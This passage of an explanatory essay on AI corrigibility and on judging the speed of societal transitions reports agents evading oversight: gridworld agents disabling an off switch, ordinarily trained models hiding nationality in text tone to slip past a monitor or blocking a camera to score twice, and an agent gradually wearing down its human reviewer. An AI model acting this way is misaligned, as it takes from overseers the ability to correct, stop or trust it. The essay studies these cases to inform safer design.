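| Agent's certainty that the action is good | Act at once | Let a perfect judge decide | Let a judge decide who errs 10% of the time |
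|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With the fallible judge, the agent does better by going ahead once it is more than about 95% certain. Even with the perfect judge, an agent that is 99% certain would go ahead if the delay lost it half a point.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person. But if it is certain of what the person wants, deferring is best only if the person never errs. Sometimes the agent is right not to defer. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, and nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also notes that an agent has less incentive to defer if it is too certain about the wishes of a person it knows to be irrational.

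The calculation relies on the agent's own certainty, which may be misplaced. Suppose the agent is 99% certain, but actions like this one turn out well only 80% of the time. It goes ahead and gets 4 on average, whereas deferring to the fallible judge would have brought it 6.8. This argument therefore gives a system the least reason to leave its off switch alone when the system is confident and wrong, which is when people most need the switch.

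Making the agent less certain also has a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with too little confidence creates less value for people, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. Uncertainty also doesn't help if the programmers made a mistake in how the agent learns. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction but isn't sure what produces it. It would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and to resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

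### Deference that doesn't depend on the sum

One reply is that the agent shouldn't recalculate each time whether to defer. Its designers can do the calculation in advance and allow for the chance that it is overconfident. In the example, always waiting for the fallible judge loses about 0.8 points per decision if the agent's 99% is accurate, and gains 2.8 if the true figure is 80%. If those are the only two possibilities, the rule is worth having when the chance that the agent is overconfident exceeds about 22%. A much lower chance would be enough if the worst mistakes lost far more than 20 points. For the agent, deference then works as a constraint in Nozick's sense, even though the designers chose it for its results.

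In his 2025 proposal, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi expresses this idea mathematically by ranking five objectives from highest to lowest priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. Their weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one.

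In the off-switch game, an agent can gain at most 10 points by bypassing the person, which happens when the person would have stopped a good action by mistake. If deferring earns 11 points, it is the better choice even for a completely certain agent. But 11 points would be too few if disabling the switch once let the agent gain on each of its next hundred tasks, just as a 1,000-point penalty only delayed Bob's conversion. The weight on deference has to exceed everything the agent could gain later, which is possible only if the task reward has an upper limit.

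Nayebi proved that the ranking still works if the agent learns the objectives with small errors. No general procedure can establish that an agent is still safe after someone tampers with it, although checks over a limited number of steps are possible. The designers also have to define deference well, because an agent might always ask permission but word its requests so that people nearly always agree. Only the objective of telling the truth would penalize this.

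### An off switch in a gridworld

Low impact doesn't guarantee corrigibility, which is a reason to rank deference separately. Krakovna and colleagues tested several impact measures in a gridworld where an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal, unless the agent disables the switch. They tested relative reachability and attainable utility against a baseline in which the agent had done nothing since the start. Under both measures, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only lost options, but left it alone when the penalty counted any difference, including gains.

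The likely explanation is that this baseline includes shutdown. If the agent does nothing, the switch ends its run, after which it can reach very few states. Suppose it could reach two states after a shutdown and eight after disabling the switch. A penalty on lost reachable states would be zero, because the agent can reach more states than in the baseline, while a penalty on any difference would count the six extra states. Keeping options open is useful when the options belong to people, but here the agent kept its own options open by staying on.

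This is weak evidence about real off switches. None of the penalties referred to the switch, so the agents that left it alone did so only as a side effect of the penalty. With the starting state as baseline, agents left the switch alone under every penalty, probably because disabling it was irreversible, but that baseline also led agents to take the diner's sushi. The difference between the two kinds of penalty didn't hold in another gridworld, where an interruption trapped the agent in place instead of ending the episode.

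### Approval for each step

A working off switch is of little use if nobody can tell when to press it, and a harmful plan may consist of steps that each look harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way of training agents at Google DeepMind that removes the reward for such plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for what happens later, so an agent can learn an early step whose only purpose is to set up a later trick. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the agent to maximise only

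$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the action and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it leads to. The myopic reward that Carroll and colleagues considered leaves out the future, whereas MONA includes as much of it as the overseer can foresee.

The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three tests, and gave both agents the same feedback on each step:

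| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program | Wrote correct but very easy tests, and programs that did badly on better tests | Earned less reward in training, but wrote programs that did better on the better tests |
| A language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it | Hid the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text | Decided about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality |
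| A gridworld agent has to push one box into a hole, watched by a camera | Blocked the camera with a box, then scored twice | Pushed in one box |

In the loan test, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In one example, a Welsh teacher and an English teacher each earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model with ordinary training praised the Welsh applicant's "very low debt-to-income ratio" but warned that the English applicant had hardly any money left over. It then based its decisions on this difference in tone.

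Neither agent meaningfully set off the monitor, so it couldn't distinguish them. The researchers exposed the trick by changing only the nationality on the applications. The ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that its overseer wouldn't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer scoring each move in advance would probably have given it a low score. Because of this limitation, the team did not recommend training the systems of 2025 with MONA, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

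MONA can work even when overseers' foresight is imperfect. In the gridworld, the agent could still do the task properly when the researchers added random errors to the approval. But with larger errors, it had to plan further ahead to succeed, which made it more likely to block the camera. MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as flattery or a program that contains the expected answers, so designers have to keep each step small enough for people to judge.

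Multi-step tricks returned when approval depended on results. In a variation of the loan test, the researchers let a second model, which was no longer learning, make the decision, and based their approval of the rewritten application on how well that decision turned out. The agent again hid the nationality in the tone, because the second model responded to it. Checking results made oversight weaker here, because it rewarded the trick that judging each step in advance had prevented.

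### When a system has shaped its overseer

An agent trained with MONA has no incentive to influence its overseer now so that later steps will be approved. But as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, it still benefits from getting its current step approved, and may do so by misleading the overseer. Letting the agent explain its actions gives the overseer more information, but also gives the agent more opportunity to mislead.

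Influence can also build up without any incentive, as it did in the simulated feeds that narrowed people's tastes. Suppose Hana reviews the changes an AI agent proposes to a hospital's computers. In January she rejects every change that has no backup. By June, after hundreds of clear explanations and no accidents, she approves nearly everything. Her approvals alone don't show whether she has learned that the agent is reliable or has stopped reading.

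Basing deference on outcomes makes this problem worse. Suppose the agent in the off-switch example is 80% certain, and its influence raises the judge's error rate from 10% to 40%. Letting the judge decide is then worth 3.2, while going ahead is worth 4. An agent that makes its overseers worse at their job can therefore gain a reason to bypass them. A fixed rule of deference removes that reason, but the overseers still make bad decisions.

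Somebody therefore also needs to check the overseer. The hospital could add a few proposals that Hana would have rejected in January to the ones she reviews, or ask a colleague who has never worked with the agent to review some of her decisions. If the two often disagree, they should find out why before assuming that the agent has misled Hana, because she may have good evidence that the colleague lacks.

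### Rules that companies have written down

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published a document on how their models should behave, and all three cover human control. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

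OpenAI's revised Model Spec includes a principle on oversight that no instruction in a conversation can override, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a report from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Models must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop them. They may object through proper channels, but they may not hide information or evade monitoring. Under the principle, a model's judgment can be wrong even when the model is confident, so confidence doesn't justify bypassing people. The August version had already barred models from making it a goal to avoid shutdown, but it had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

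By contrast, OpenAI has loosened its rule that a model should limit and report side effects. Nobody could override the rule before, but users can now waive it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets this change. Without explicit and specific permission, a model still may not burden the user far beyond what the request implies, or harm other people beyond what social norms allow. Models must also treat side effects as real when a task looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. OpenAI reasons that it can measure a model's safety properly only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

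One of the document's examples closely resembles Alice's case. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether the user means to make an exception or would like to wait before deciding, rather than order it straight away or flatly refuse. That seems a sensible compromise between the earlier wish and the later one. It wouldn't have helped Alice much, though, because her assistant had already eased the worries that might have made her say no.

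Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also gives human oversight priority over a model's own judgment, whether or not the model is persuaded by the reasons for this. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, but it may not use deception or sabotage to resist a legitimate attempt to stop or correct Claude. According to the constitution, pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's emphasis on rules of action.

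Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task if the only way to succeed is to work around the rules. At the time of publication, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Written rules are only evidence of what a company wants. OpenAI admits that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). Even a model that followed the rules perfectly would let its overseers redirect it towards a worse aim as easily as towards a better one. The Model Spec therefore limits the duty to accept correction to legitimate decisions by the people responsible for governing the model, but somebody must still decide who those people are and what they may order.

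## Judging the transition in public policy

Governments often make changes that no single person could authorise or refuse. They usually judge these changes by *cost-benefit analysis*, which puts a money value on a policy's gains and losses. A policy passes if its gains exceed its losses. In its simplest form, the analysis compares two end states.

Suppose a trade deal would raise a country's yearly income from 100 to 102 once everyone has adjusted. A comparison of end states favours the deal however long the adjustment takes. But if income first falls to 97 for ten years, the country loses 30 in total and needs another 15 years at 102 to make it up. If the dip lasts one year, the country needs only a year and a half. A careful economist would include those losses, but an analysis of the transition would also look at who bore them, whether those people had time to adapt and whether anyone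 compensated them.

### The enclosure of the English commons

Polanyi (1944), in *The Great Transformation*, argued that economists had misjudged the English enclosures by looking at them only in economic terms. Lords hedged off open fields and common land, often to replace crops with sheep. By the usual measures, enclosure was an improvement, since enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as unenclosed land and the wool supplied a growing cloth industry. But villagers lost their houses and their share of the common, and nothing guaranteed that the new industry would employ them in time.

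The Crown tried to hold back enclosure from the 1490s to the 1640s. Later historians called its laws futile because enclosure went ahead anyway. Polanyi replied that slowing a change can be worthwhile even if nobody can stop it: "The rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction." Governments can often control only the rate. For Polanyi, the outcome depended on whether people who lost their living could find another before the change ruined them.

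The principle is sound, but Polanyi's evidence that the Crown applied it successfully is weak. Lords packed juries with their own servants, and some escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field of grass. Polanyi concedes that the laws against enclosure never seemed to obstruct it seriously, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they slowed it enough to save the country from grave damage.

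In a foreword to the 2001 edition, the economist Joseph Stiglitz applied the argument to Russia after communism, where reformers freed markets before the country had the laws and institutions to support them. The economy shrank by almost half, and the share of people in poverty rose from 2% to nearly 50%. The reforms were too fast, and many Russians also thought the sale of state property was illegitimate.

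### Places recovered, but many workers did not

Economists have much better data on the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports into the United States in the early 2000s. In *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) estimate that the surge eliminated 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. The loss was modest for the whole labour market but severe for towns that made furniture or textiles.

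The team compared more exposed areas with less exposed ones up to 2019. They followed both the places and the people who had worked there in 2000, and the two came out very differently:

| | The places | Their manufacturing workers in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Growth outside manufacturing had made up for the lost jobs by 2013 | Few moved to other industries, and most stayed in manufacturing until they retired |
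| Pay | About two thirds of the job growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs | Earnings stayed below those of similar workers elsewhere, though the best-paid caught up |
| Movement | Young adults and immigrants took many of the new jobs | Workers became less likely to move away |

Anyone who compared only the number of jobs in 2000 and 2019 would have seen a recovery, but most of the people who had lost out weren't part of it. Even the places recovered only partly, because their populations grew faster than employment.

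The United States as a whole made small gains from trade with China, according to Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021), which summarises research by Autor, Dorn and Hanson. Their paper of the same name (2021) found that average real incomes had apparently fallen in many areas, even on generous estimates of what shoppers saved. The winners could in principle have compensated the losers, but the main federal programme for displaced workers had a "vanishingly small" effect on incomes in the affected areas. Hanson told Brookings that these findings don't challenge the idea that free trade raises national income, and that the question is how to prevent concentrated hardship.

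These studies compare shocks of different sizes rather than different speeds, so they don't measure how much harm a slower change would have done. But they give a reason to think it would have done less. More than half of the long-run fall in manufacturing employment came from young people not entering the industry, who therefore didn't have to be retrained to leave it. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. Manufacturing's share of American jobs fell from 13.2% to 8.4% over 20 years, a relative decline of about 2.2% a year, which retirements alone could roughly have covered. Some towns lost their factories faster than this average, so a limit on the speed of change would have to apply locally.

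### Gradual disempowerment

The displaced workers still had votes. Autor and colleagues report that areas exposed to Chinese imports became more likely to elect politicians from the right wing of the Republican party. *Gradual disempowerment* is the fear that AI could slowly take away people's means of pushing back, without any system ever seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues set out the argument in 2025, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, summarises and criticises it. Its main steps are:

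1. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy, pay taxes, create and vote.
2. AI systems will become better or cheaper than people in most of these roles.
3. Competition will push each organisation to replace people, even if nobody wants the overall result.
4. Organisations that need people less will respond to them less.
5. Losses in one area weaken people in the others. For example, those with no economic power find it harder to influence politics.
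6. After enough of these losses, people won't be able to regain control.

Step 4 is open to doubt. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments are careful not to offend them because they vote, which suggests that legal rights can outlast economic usefulness. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that such rights would also erode, which is why step 5 matters so much to the argument.

Jedlička objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People can also counteract a change by noticing it, organising and fighting it. They may even react before the change arrives, as customers can ruin a healthy bank because they expect it to fail. Jedlička calls a break in society caused by the expectation of extremely advanced AI a *social singularity*, and thinks the most serious disruption could come from such a break as well as from the technology itself.

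This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but resistance doesn't always succeed. In Polanyi's account, several thousand peasants died in Kett's Rebellion, and the enclosures continued. Resistance also depends on leverage. A strike works because the factory needs its workers, and if step 2 is right, it will need them less and less. People would then have the best chance of changing course early, when they have the least evidence that they need to.

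The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect organisations to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. That would help screen out systems that misbehave, but it is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, which requires only that the systems work well enough for people to keep handing over decisions.

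### Counting who can still decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to measure this loss. Their model, developed for the research organisation RAND, uses *social choice theory*, the mathematics of group decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose members can settle a decision if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

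Suppose a board of five decides by majority how to run a city's water supply. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten ways to pick three. The city then replaces the board's members with AI systems, one at a time:

| AI members | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
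| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

After the third replacement, the AI systems on the board can decide without any person, and the people can no longer decide anything without an AI system's vote, including whether to bring back a human member. A comparison with the previous month would show only that one more member had changed, much like the second replacement.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who belongs to them. On the water board, the size never changes, so the problem is visible only in the membership. The worst case in their model is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. Such a coalition could in principle consist of people, which would be a familiar dictatorship or oligarchy.

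They distinguish three ways for people to lose influence: organisations can remove people from decisions, give AI systems a vote, or let an AI system choose which options people see, which is called *agenda control*. If a system reduces twenty plans for the water supply to three, a board of five humans may never hear about the plan they would have preferred. Counting votes would not reveal this unless somebody also treated the choice of options as a decision.

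Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to track participation over time, because no single change looks catastrophic, just as no single turn of the self-torturer's dial does. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over* (2026), Boudreaux suggests monitoring how often people override an AI system's advice and how long they have to decide.

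A minimum level of human participation is useful, but it can be met by people who no longer exercise judgment. Hana, the hospital reviewer who had come to approve nearly everything, would count towards it whether or not she still read the proposals. A minimum can also protect only people's power to block decisions. If the water board needed at least one human vote for every decision, its two remaining people could together block anything but still couldn't change anything without help. Moon and Boudreaux therefore also advise organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping people who know how to do the work. Their model doesn't show that people are losing control now, or how quickly they might.

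### What European law judges

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act takes both the path and the result into account. It bans certain manipulative, deceptive or subliminal techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban probably wouldn't cover Ruth's assistant, which used a hidden technique, because moving her support for a proposal from 40 to 70 probably wouldn't count as significant harm. It probably wouldn't cover Leo's betting company either, because although the company did him serious harm, it told him the odds and used no obvious deception.

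Without the harm condition, the ban might cover a good deal of ordinary advertising, and without the technique condition, it might cover honest advice that turned out badly. But requiring both means that a regulator who finds a company secretly steering its users must still show that harm is likely, and process harm, in Akbulut and colleagues' sense, isn't enough.

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates the path by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone is like. The requirement applies even if nobody has proved that the profiled feed did any harm. Users can switch to the other version, but the experiment on X suggests that switching may not undo the changes the profiled feed has already caused.

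The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, has a stricter rule about steps. Where a company relies on consent to use personal data, withdrawing that consent must be as easy as giving it. A user who consented with one click shouldn't have to write a letter to withdraw. A regulator can check this without knowing the user's preferences or how they changed. But withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use of the data unlawful. The rule also covers data rather than opinions, so withdrawing consent doesn't reverse a change of mind if an assistant has already persuaded someone.

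### Who can consent for a society?

People cannot opt out of a change to their whole society the way they can refuse an operation or close an app. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, addresses this problem for AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. Its signatories want a ban on developing such AI until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

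The scientific condition is mainly about the destination, and the public one is about consent. Both need much interpretation. The statement doesn't specify how much support counts as strong, or whether the public means the voters of one country or everyone alive. If 70% of the world's adults voted yes, well over a billion people would still face a risk they had rejected, and children and future generations would face it without having voted.

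The technology could also influence the vote. The experiment on universal basic income showed that one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot can shift support considerably. Companies that want to build superintelligence already run chatbots that voters would probably consult. The result of a poll taken after such conversations wouldn't by itself show whether voters had given informed consent or been swayed by a campaign.

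Democracies normally handle disagreement through *losers' consent*, political scientists' term for the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept the decision as fair. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help build this consent. They made a tool in which an AI interviews people for 45 minutes about their lives and views. Other people can then explore a map of opinions on a proposal and listen to clips from the interviews. In an experiment with 181 participants, the map made people trust the process more and see it as more legitimate, even though all of them saw decisions that went against their preferences. It didn't consistently make them more willing to engage with those who disagreed.

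That is a promising result for questions like those in the experiment, which included the minimum wage and hiring. But a process can seem fair without being fair, and a tool that only made it seem fairer would be another way of steering people. Losers usually accept defeat partly because they can try again. Someone who loses a vote on the minimum wage can campaign to reverse it next year. If superintelligence turned out to be uncontrollable, there would be no next vote, so a simple majority seems too low a bar.

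Requiring unanimity wouldn't solve the problem, because anyone who preferred the status quo could block any change. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban also leaves some people worse off, and the state owes them reasons too.

### The victims of delay

Some of the people who lose from a delay would die before the benefits of AI arrived. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that a safe superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who is considering a dangerous operation but is also in danger without it.

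The simplest version of the argument assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would either kill everyone at once, with probability $x$, or extend life expectancy to 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the 40 years only to 60, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

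Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research is reducing the risk. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, each year of research removes a fifth of the remaining risk, and people have a 2.5% chance each year of dying from something else:

| Years of waiting | Chance of surviving the wait | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 80.0% |
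| 1 | 97.5% | 16% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 10.2% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 88.1% | 6.6% | 82.3% |
| 10 | 77.6% | 2.1% | 76.0% |

With these invented numbers, waiting three years is best. In Bostrom's own models, the best wait is also usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. If research is very slow, though, the best wait can be shorter because, as with option value, waiting does little good if we learn nothing in the meantime.

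The average hides a conflict between people of different ages. An 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying each year is most likely to survive both the wait and the launch if the launch happens now. A 20-year-old with a 0.1% chance would do best to wait about 17 years. They could agree on every fact about AI and still want different dates. A surgeon can ask the one patient who will bear the risk, but here everyone bears it.

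The calculation also leaves out people who don't exist yet. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would look at the risk at launch, which keeps falling, and would wait much longer. In a note opening the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that a full judgment would have to include other important factors. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom's advice is somewhat more cautious than that reading suggests. For many of the scenarios, he recommends that developers reach highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

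In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. They think nobody can soundly estimate the risk, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to use. The table supports their worry, since an initial risk of 5% instead of 20% would make it best to launch immediately. But whatever the numbers, Bostrom is still right that people who want a delay should count its victims, just as people who want speed should count those it leaves behind.

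### Rivals, resilience and red tape

If one country pauses AI development, others may not. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that adversaries can match the most advanced AI within months, and that downloadable models are also only months behind. AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to the hard-to-get enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require, so they expect that a government trying to keep powerful models scarce would have to license releases, restrict downloadable models and keep adding new controls. An international agreement could change what rivals do, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

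Careful procedures can also protect those who are already ahead. Limits on who may build powerful AI reduce competition, and requirements that a large company can easily meet may shut out a small one. Opening trade with China more slowly would have protected American factory workers, but shoppers would have paid higher prices for longer and Chinese workers would have waited longer for better jobs. The reversal test also applies to speed. Anyone who objects to both a faster and a slower pace should explain why the present pace is right.

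Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is *resilience*, which means preparing to limit and recover from harm without having to predict exactly what will happen. Their examples include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, better defences for hospitals and power grids, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Many of these measures would be useful however AI develops. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that resilience matters for more diffuse risks. A slow loss of influence fits that description.

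Resilience is much like Popper's case for reforms that people can correct, and it too works only for harms that people can recover from, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, and not for extinction. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. If that gains only a few months, they want governments to spend the time strengthening defences. They admit that governments have been slow to do this, and blame the many points at which somebody in the American system can block a decision. Too much procedure can therefore leave a society less able to correct its mistakes, even when there was a good reason for each check.

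Some forms of resilience would also make the worst case harder to handle. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making powerful AI widely available so that defenders can use it, but concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They respond that policymakers should proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. That is reasonable as long as the warning comes before the harm is irreversible and people still have the authority and skills to act on it.
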